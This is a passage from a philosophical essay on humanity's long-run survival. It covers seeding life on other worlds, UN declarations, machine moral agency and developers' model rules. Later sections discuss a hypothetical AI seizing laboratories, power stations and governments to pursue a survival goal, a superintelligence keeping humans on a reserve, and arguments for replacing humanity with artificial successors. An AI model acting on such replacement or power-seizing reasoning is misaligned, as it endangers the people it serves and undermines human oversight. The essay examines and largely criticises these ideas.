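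O'Brien has another objection that doesn't depend on adding up pleasure and pain. Those who create sentient beings owe them something, as parents do, and nobody could care for animals that evolve around another star a billion years after the launch. Appealing to the non-identity problem doesn't answer this, because a child whose parents abandon her at birth can complain even if her life turns out to be worth living. A defender could say that the senders are more like remote ancestors than parents, and that remote ancestors don't owe anyone daily care, but the senders would be deliberately starting a world, which most ancestors didn't set out to do.

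Sandberg and Soryl (2025), in *To seed or not to seed*, weigh the protection that seeding offers against the risk of astronomical amounts of suffering. They also consider that launching the capsules may be irreversible and that the world lacks the coordination to control it. Mautner expects that individuals or small groups living in space could launch a mission. If twenty groups were able to, and each independently had a 10% chance of deciding to go ahead, the chance that at least one would is 88%.

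Waiting also means losing places that life could have reached. According to the blog Centauri Dreams, Sandberg and Soryl estimate that the expansion of the universe puts three galaxies out of reach every year, and with them about a billion potentially habitable planets. This is a tiny share of what is within reach, so a century of further thought would lose very little.

### Searching for other minds

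If conscious beings live on many worlds, consciousness would survive the end of humanity, so it would be useful to know whether they do. Ćirković and Katić (2022) claim in *Extraterrestrial intelligence and moral standing* that we have a moral duty to search for them.

Ćirković and Katić argue that seeking moral education is laudable, and that beings who always act on sound moral reasoning could provide it. If such beings are possible at all, some probably live on other planets. Most Earth-like planets are much older than ours, by a median of about 2 billion years, so their inhabitants may have had longer to learn. Ćirković and Katić think that those who survived their own weapons probably did so by becoming morally better.

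This shows at most that searching is laudable, and Ćirković and Katić concede that establishing a duty to search would need a more careful analysis. A civilization's survival is also weak evidence of its virtue. It might avoid nuclear war because one tyrant controls all the weapons, and it might treat other species as badly as we treat hens.

Their supporting argument bears more directly on survival. If human values exist nowhere else, people have to protect them, which requires knowing about dangers in space and rivals for its resources. If others share those values or have better ones, we could learn from them. Ćirković and Katić conclude that we ought to search in either case. The argument is reasonable, though its first half would also justify much ordinary astronomy.

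Unlike listening for signals from other civilizations, sending them might commit us to something. Baum would hold off on long, powerful broadcasts because nobody can take them back and there is no hurry. Weaker broadcasts that blend in with stray radio and television signals make no real difference. Ćirković and Katić think advanced astronomers could detect us whatever we do. If so, broadcasting is less dangerous than it seems, but also less useful.

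### Two declarations on future generations

In 1997 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the *Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations*. It says present generations should strive to maintain and perpetuate humankind, with respect for human dignity, and to pass on an Earth that human activity has not irreversibly damaged. It also says that nobody may undermine the nature and form of human life, which seems to rule out the altered descendants Mautner imagines. Governments referred to it again in UNESCO's 2017 *Declaration of Ethical Principles in Relation to Climate Change*.

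The United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) covers more subjects but says less about survival. World leaders pledge to promote peace, equality, education, health and a sustainable environment. They also promise to analyze risks better and prepare more for global shocks, and say that the poorest should not bear a disproportionate share of the cost. The text never mentions human extinction. It defines future generations as those that "do not yet exist, and who will inherit this planet", which assumes that somebody will inherit it. Its pledge to cooperate on demographic trends, including declining birth rates, comes closest to the question in Glover's story.

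Neither declaration is a treaty. The General Assembly adopted the 2024 text without a vote as part of *The Pact for the Future* (2024), and a resolution of this kind doesn't legally bind states. The *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (2023) claim that international law already gives states binding obligations towards future people, but experts wrote these principles and governments may not accept them. Even if the experts are right, human rights would protect whoever comes to exist and would not give anyone a right to be born.

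Both declarations treat nature mainly as something people inherit, so animals have no claims of their own under either. The 2024 definition also fits badly with people born on Mars, who would inherit a different planet.

### Signs that people are meeting the duty

Survival by itself is poor evidence that a generation has done its duty. A generation that runs a 10% risk of extinction for no good reason will still survive nine times out of ten. Extinction doesn't prove neglect either, since the disaster might have been impossible to prevent. What people did about the dangers they knew of is better evidence.

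A government that spends much less to prevent a death in a global catastrophe than to prevent one on the roads is neglecting even the people now alive. Backups should also be independent. Copies of a seed collection should be kept where no single war or flood could reach them all, and a settlement on Mars should be able to last for decades after the final supply ship. If its people can't refuse to have children, or can't leave, the settlement fails Schwartz's test even if it can keep them alive.

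It would be a bad sign if a private group launched microbes towards another star, or began a powerful broadcast, before anyone else could object. It would be encouraging if governments agreed in advance on who may decide such things.

The United Nations General Assembly will review the 2024 declaration during its eighty-third session, which opens in September 2028, and the Secretary-General must report on what governments have done. An observer could check whether the report lists laws and budgets or mostly more meetings, and whether anyone has added a sentence about extinction.

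## Artificial agents as bearers of the duty and as successors

Much of the work that long-run survival requires would outlast any government that started it. A shade protecting the Earth from a brightening Sun, for example, would need repairs for hundreds of millions of years, and people might prefer to leave those repairs to machines. The machines might be mere tools, or they might have a duty to keep the shade working. Whether artificial beings could be our successors is a separate question, because a machine could guard humanity without mattering morally, and artificial beings might be worth preserving even if, like newborn babies, they had no duties.

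### Whether a machine could have the duty

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) argues that something can be a moral agent without free will, feelings or any mental states. Floridi and Sanders require an agent to be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. Suppose a program runs the air supply of a town on Mars. It is interactive because it opens valves when carbon dioxide rises, autonomous because it starts its own maintenance at night, and adaptable because it changes its rules as it learns how much air the townspeople use. On their view, the program is good if all its actions keep the oxygen above a threshold, here the level people need, and evil if any of them lets it fall below that.

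They add that agency depends on a "level of abstraction", meaning the features an observer chooses to describe. A resident who notices the air improving from month to month sees something that adapts, while an engineer who reads the code may see only fixed instructions for updating some numbers.

This is a practical way to judge what machines do, but it doesn't show that the program owes the townspeople anything. The program would count as good even if it kept them alive through a lucky fault. Floridi and Sanders deliberately separate morality from responsibility, and the question here is about responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes between blaming someone for what has happened and working out what someone ought to do in future. A duty to secure survival concerns what someone ought to do, and only a being that can weigh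 reasons can have it. If Mogensen is right to suspect that rational agency requires consciousness, the program would have to be conscious to have this duty.

*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (Passamonti, 2024) argues that machines that learn moral principles from examples of human conduct can't be moral agents. Passamonti thinks a moral agent must check each new act against its earlier commitments and be certain to reach a decision. But Alan Turing proved that no program can predict, for every program and every input, whether that program will finish or run forever. Passamonti imagines a military drone that might therefore never finish choosing between two actions. However, Turing's proof doesn't imply that this drone will get stuck, and engineers could give it a time limit and a safe default. People also sometimes fail to decide, and they are still moral agents.

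The computer scientist Joanna Bryson starts from the fact that people choose both what to build and whom to hold responsible. She argues that a society would not benefit from making machines that are moral agents or patients. A company that could pass responsibility to its robot would escape blame for whatever the robot did, and punishing the robot would deter nobody. Bryson accepts that a machine can recognize and choose the socially better of two actions, but she would hold its owner or maker responsible, much as we hold owners responsible for their dogs. She also argues against building machines that can suffer, fear extinction or long for status, because we would owe them something and have to compete with them, and we can build useful machines without these traits.

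Floridi and Sanders don't hold their artificial agents responsible either, so Bryson disagrees with them less than it first appears. Her proposal would work well for a shade that needed repairs for a few centuries. Over a hundred million years, though, somebody in every generation would have to inherit responsibility for it. If humanity died out while the shade was still protecting other animals, it would have no owner, and either the machine itself would owe the animals its care or nobody would.

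### Which arguments would apply to an artificial agent

If, despite Bryson's advice, someone builds a machine that can act for moral reasons, some of the arguments for survival would apply to it just as they apply to us. On the total view, a happy life makes the world better whoever brings it about. A contractualist would expect the machine to respect people's claim not to be killed, because the victim has the same complaint whether the killer is a human or a machine. Jonas bases responsibility on power over something vulnerable, and a machine that controlled the Earth's sunlight would have more of that power than any parent has over a child.

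Other arguments depend on the bearer of the duty being human. Riedener's begins with the natural inclinations God gave human beings, which a machine would not have. Scheffler's is about people whose projects need successors, but a machine that could continue its own work indefinitely might not need any.

Frick's argument is somewhere in between. If humanity has final value, any agent that understands this has a reason to help it last, but that reason seems strongest for those who belong to humanity or know it well. A machine that had learned from millions of human books might know humanity very well. Kaczmarek and Beard could add that such a machine has benefited from the sacrifices of scientists and soldiers, although few of them intended to benefit machines.

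A machine that accepted only the total view would be a dangerous guardian, because it would have a reason to replace us as soon as it could create happier beings. Respecting people's claims, or the final value of humanity, would give it reasons to protect existing humans.

### How a stronger mind might regard humanity

In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) tries to work out how a sentient superintelligence, a machine with feelings and far greater abilities than ours, might judge us. He compares the situation to learning that alien spaceships will arrive in 2040 and that their crews have seen all our broadcasts. He proposes eight principles that such a mind might hold and says how confident he is in each.

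| Principle | What it would mean | Van Belle's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Recurprocity" | It treats humans as it hopes stronger beings will treat it | High |
| Increasing morality | Being more conscious makes it kinder and fairer | Low |
| Increasing moral acuity | It makes finer distinctions, and judges individuals separately from humanity | High |
| Increasing diversity | Superintelligences differ morally more than people do, for better and worse | High |
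| Insurance | It preserves humans in case they have qualities that machines can't reproduce | High |
| Precaution | It protects beings that might be sentient | High |
| Bloodline | It favours humans as its makers | Low |
| Gradualism | It gives less sentient species fewer rights and resources | High |

Van Belle acknowledges that "there is no supporting empirical evidence" for these principles, and he calls his confidence levels subjective and tentative.

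He coined the word "recurprocity", from "recursive" and "reciprocity", for the idea that a superintelligence that treats humans well can hope for similar treatment from any stronger successor it may one day have. But being kind to the weak doesn't in itself make the strong any kinder, just as sparing a spider doesn't protect a person from a bear. The hope is reasonable only if the successor will learn from the example or judge its predecessor by it. A machine that designed its own successor could more easily make it friendly from the start. Humans are also a discouraging precedent, since many of us would want stronger beings to treat us kindly but still buy eggs from caged hens.

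Recurprocity is more convincing as a moral principle than as a prediction. If an agent says its greater abilities entitle it to everything humans have, it must accept that a still more capable agent would be entitled to everything it has. This gives it a reason to accept limits on what the strong may take, even if no stronger agent ever appears.

The list offers humans little reassurance overall. Gradualism would let the machine put its own needs first, and the machine could satisfy the insurance principle by keeping a few thousand people on a reserve. Van Belle has little confidence in the two items that would probably help humans most, increasing morality and bloodline.

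### What developers tell their models

AI developers already write rules for the models they build. The *Model Spec* (2025) states that "Human safety and human rights are paramount to OpenAI's mission" and that OpenAI's models should "never be used to facilitate critical and high severity harms", such as crimes against humanity. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company rejects AI "whose benefits or control are concentrated in the hands of a few".

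Anthropic sets out the rules for its Claude models in *Claude's Constitution* (2026). According to Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI 'constitution'* (2026), these rules require Claude not to "kill or disempower" humanity. Claude should also "refuse to assist with actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic itself asks. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes this passage, in which Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. The rules don't cover all of Anthropic's models, since some for specialized uses "don't fully fit this constitution".

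These passages mostly express the least demanding duty, not to cause extinction or help anyone cause it. They don't require a model to secure humanity's survival by any means that would work. That seems wise, because a model with that goal might have a reason to seize control of laboratories, power stations and governments. Anthropic's rule about power would prevent this if Claude followed it, but people could disagree about what counts as "illegitimate", for example if a parliament voted to sell all of a country's power stations to one company.

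OpenAI gives another reason for caution about ambitious moral goals. If it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Anthropic's soldier example gives the model a larger role in refusing wrongful orders. This could help if a government or Anthropic itself tried to misuse the model, but it also relies more on the model's good judgement.

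Nobody can tell from a model's rules alone whether it will follow them. An article in Lawfare argues that we can't know Claude's "character" the way we might know a person's, because even its developers don't fully understand how it works, and the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its answer.

### The Difficult Question

A machine that followed these rules would not replace humanity on its own initiative, but people might decide that it should. Baum and Owe ask what they call the Difficult Question: if we could replace humans with something superior in every morally relevant respect, and all humans would die as a result, should we do it? They ask the same question about all life on Earth.

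There are strong intuitions both for and against replacing humanity with better artificial successors. If we can create something better than ourselves, it seems good to do so, and species membership doesn't seem to matter in itself. But humanity is good despite its flaws, and its extinction could be an immense loss. It also seems unfair, and far too demanding, to ask people to bring about their own deaths and those of their families and friends.

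The phrase "in every morally relevant respect" obscures much of the difficulty. If humanity has a final value that nothing else can have, no replacement is superior in every respect, and the question doesn't arise. Someone who rejects this view would still have to decide whether the replacements are superior. Baum and Owe stipulate that they are, but nobody could take that for granted.

The superior beings might also have to decide whether to step aside. Baum and Owe imagine machines that, while rebuilding the universe, discover a better design than their own and must decide whether to make way for this third kind of being. If beings must always step aside for better ones, then nobody, however happy or wise, may keep existing once something better is possible. Baum and Owe suggest letting each kind keep its own region, an extension of their Earth-Cosmos Binary. But the same reasoning seems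 to allow humans to keep their region too.

### Shiller's argument for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that once we can create artificial beings with significantly better lives than ours, and support them more efficiently, we should let humanity die out and leave the Earth's resources to them. Shiller doesn't want anyone to be killed or forced. People could have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each human generation could be much smaller than the last. The last humans would have their artificial descendants for company.

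Shiller assumes that we will be able to give artificial minds anything that matters morally in natural ones, including consciousness, love and artistic insight, and that it will be comparatively easy to leave out ageing, cruelty and our other defects. The second assumption may be optimistic for machines that learn from what people write. Van Belle advises developers to minimise hateful and violent material in training data, which suggests that these machines will learn our vices unless someone filters them out.

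Shiller's argument begins with a principle most people accept, that we should not benefit ourselves when future generations would lose far more than we gain, even if our choice affects who will exist. This rules out exhausting the soil for cheap food. Shiller then defends a matching principle, that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when we would have to give up comparatively little.

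Shiller sees no good way to accept the first principle and reject the second. The view that harming people is worse than failing to help them doesn't justify treating the two differently, because, given the non-identity problem, exhausting the soil doesn't lower any particular person's well-being. Shiller concludes that exhausting the soil is wrong because it leads to a worse-off population instead of a better-off one. Having human children when we could create artificial ones with much better lives has the same result.

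Finneron-Burns can object to exhausting the soil on the different ground that whoever farms it later will have a serious complaint. A human child with an ordinary, happy life has no such complaint just because a machine could have been happier. One can therefore condemn leaving people in hardship without accepting a duty to create the best-off beings possible.

Shiller also argues that future benefits must count for something, because almost every large policy has some bad effects and could not otherwise be justified. That is true, but benefits can count without being weighty enough to justify ending humanity. Shiller himself says that replacing ourselves would be the good and decent thing to do, but that the right to decide what kind of children to have may permit us to refuse.

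He answers the objection that overcoming obstacles makes life better by saying that we could give artificial beings obstacles too, chosen to suit them better than ours happen to suit us. He thinks improving humans instead would be harder than starting afresh, because evolution did not make our bodies easy to repair, and even perfected humans would need a great deal of land and food. This is one of his stronger replies, although someone who cherishes humanity wouldn't mind using some extra land and food to sustain it.

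### Final value, consent and fairness

Someone can refuse to let Cohen's museum melt down its statue while admitting that the new one would be better, and Frick's argument supports the same attitude to humanity. This attachment to our species need not be a prejudice, though Shiller suspects it is a bias like favouring one's own race or sex. A mother who wouldn't exchange her daughter for a happier child isn't prejudiced against happy children. She would be at fault if she let another child starve to buy her daughter luxuries, and humans could be at fault in the same way if artificial beings already existed and needed what we were using, but until they exist there is nobody to treat unfairly.

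Shiller would allow a small number of humans to survive in separate communities if the species has value in itself, but he doubts that it matters whether there are many. This largely answers Frick's argument, which doesn't require a large population. Whether it answers the argument fully depends on how the communities live. They would be continuing humanity's history if they governed themselves, taught their children and made new discoveries, but hardly if they were a few families that machines kept as specimens.

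Scheffler's conjecture raises a different problem for Shiller's principle, which applies only when we would sacrifice comparatively little. If people need successors to give their work a point, they might lose a great deal if humanity ended. Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* suggests that artificial beings with human-like lives could be those successors and so make our lives more meaningful. This seems plausible for a physicist, whose artificial students might solve her problem, but it would be less comforting to someone who had spent her life looking for a cure for human infertility.

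Shiller avoids the most obvious objection about consent by ruling out force. But if people are free to refuse, some probably will, and their children will keep humanity going. His plan would then lead to a world of many artificial beings and some humans, unless every remaining human chose to stop having children. Jonas would object even if they all agreed, because he holds that no generation may make that choice for those who would have followed.

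Baum and Owe see a related difficulty in any agreement about the cosmos. A compromise is fair to the people who take part because nobody has to accept anything they object to, but animals and future beings can't take part. Someone could represent them, but the parties would also be deciding which future beings will exist to be represented. So neither Shiller's supporters nor his opponents can treat a majority vote on replacement as settling whether it is fair.

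Fairness to the people who have to carry out the plan also matters. Ending humanity by having no biological children would be far less demanding than ending it by mass death, but many people want such children more than almost anything else. Shiller thinks it may be unfair to create humans with worse lives merely for the sake of diversity. Their parents could answer that they want a child for reasons other than diversity, and that the child will probably be glad to be alive.

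### Whether successors would last longer

If the aim is long-run survival, successors need to last as well as be happy. In *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?*, Conklin (2023) doubts that the AI super-beneficiaries described by Shulman and Bostrom would last. Conklin allows that a utilitarian might have a pro tanto duty to create them, but argues that the danger they would pose to themselves and to humanity overrides this duty.

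Conklin's argument resembles the case for having fewer children because of climate change. A smaller human population could live on renewable resources, but artificial minds would need rare metals, which are finite and hard to extract, and making their hardware would pollute soil and water. Shiller instead expects artificial beings to use resources more efficiently and leave more of the Earth to nature. Conklin's worry is reasonable if future machines resemble today's, but a very capable civilization might recycle its metals or mine asteroids. Nobody knows how to build a conscious machine, so neither Conklin nor Shiller can know what one would need.

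Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that general intelligence, the ability to solve many different kinds of problem, may endanger the species that has it. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, compared with more than 450 million for horseshoe crabs and at least 2.7 billion for cyanobacteria. Mass extinctions haven't favoured clever species. In birds, larger brains go with lower death rates, but that doesn't show that intelligence helps a species last for millions of years. Humans have also invented ways to destroy themselves. Klotz thinks an artificial general intelligence would inherit this problem even if its values matched ours, so anyone who wants to create such beings has a duty of caution.

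The comparison with horseshoe crabs is weaker than it seems. We notice this group of species because it has lasted, but countless other groups without general intelligence have died out. Organisms without intelligence can also change the planet in dangerous ways. Cyanobacteria filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to many other microbes, though the cyanobacteria survived.

Klotz's warning still matters for any intelligent successor. If its risk of extinction were a constant 0.1% per century, its chance of lasting a million years would be about one in 22,000. To have an even chance of lasting as long as horseshoe crabs have, its risk would have to fall to about one in 6.5 million per century. Greater intelligence might help it reduce the risk, but could also help it invent new dangers. Yet life without intelligence is safer only for a limited time, because it can't build a sunshade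 when the Sun becomes too bright.

### A gamble on consciousness

Shiller admits that it is very reasonable to think we could never know whether we had created artificial minds. Suppose scientists give some proposed successors a 20% chance of being conscious, and that their future will be worth ten times as much as humanity's if they are conscious and nothing if they aren't. Suppose also that they would replace all humans and animals, and that there are no other conscious beings in the universe.

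Suppose humanity's future is worth 1, and the machines' future is worth 10 if they are conscious and 0 if they are not. With a 20% chance that they are conscious, replacing humanity has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2. This is twice the value of humanity's future, and replacement would have the higher expected value at any probability above 10%. But it also carries an 80% chance that nobody will ever experience anything again, even though the machines might still write poems about sunsets.

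| Ground | If the successors are conscious | If they are not | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Ten times as much value | No value | Replace, if there is no third option |
| Frick's final value | Humanity is lost, unless they count as part of it | Humanity is lost | Refuse |
| Jonas's imperative | Genuine human life ends | Genuine human life ends | Refuse |
| Contractualism | Wrong if anyone is forced | Wrong if anyone is forced | Only with everyone's free agreement |
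| Taylor's biocentrism | All animals are lost, but not plants or microbes | All animals are lost, but not plants or microbes | Refuse |
| Overriding priority to suffering | Depends on how much they suffer | All suffering ends | May favour replacement |

The last row should worry anyone who wants consciousness to survive. Someone who cares only about suffering could see the 80% chance as an advantage, since an unconscious civilization would contain no suffering. These two people could support the same replacement programme while hoping for opposite results.

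Frick and Jonas would refuse even if consciousness were certain, because they want to preserve humanity. Someone who cares about conscious beings of any kind has to take the probability more seriously, and may reasonably think that an average gain does not justify risking the loss of all experience. If unconscious beings can be moral patients, as Mogensen suggests is possible, the worse outcome would be less bad, but nobody in it would enjoy anything.

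Even the total view supports immediate replacement only if we can't find out more first. With a reliable test, we could replace humanity if the successors were conscious and continue as we are if they weren't. That is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 on average, so waiting for the test would be better unless the delay destroyed more than about 29% of the future's value. Baum and Owe mention proposals for humanity to reflect for a long time before deciding what to do with the cosmos, and on these figures a few centuries of reflection would lose little value compared with what we could gain.

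If no such test is possible, we could keep 1% of resources for humans and give the rest to the successors. If value rises in proportion to resources, this is worth 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 1.99, only half a percent less than complete replacement. Some conscious beings would then survive even if the successors felt nothing, though the humans would still need a way to stop the successors from taking the last 1%.
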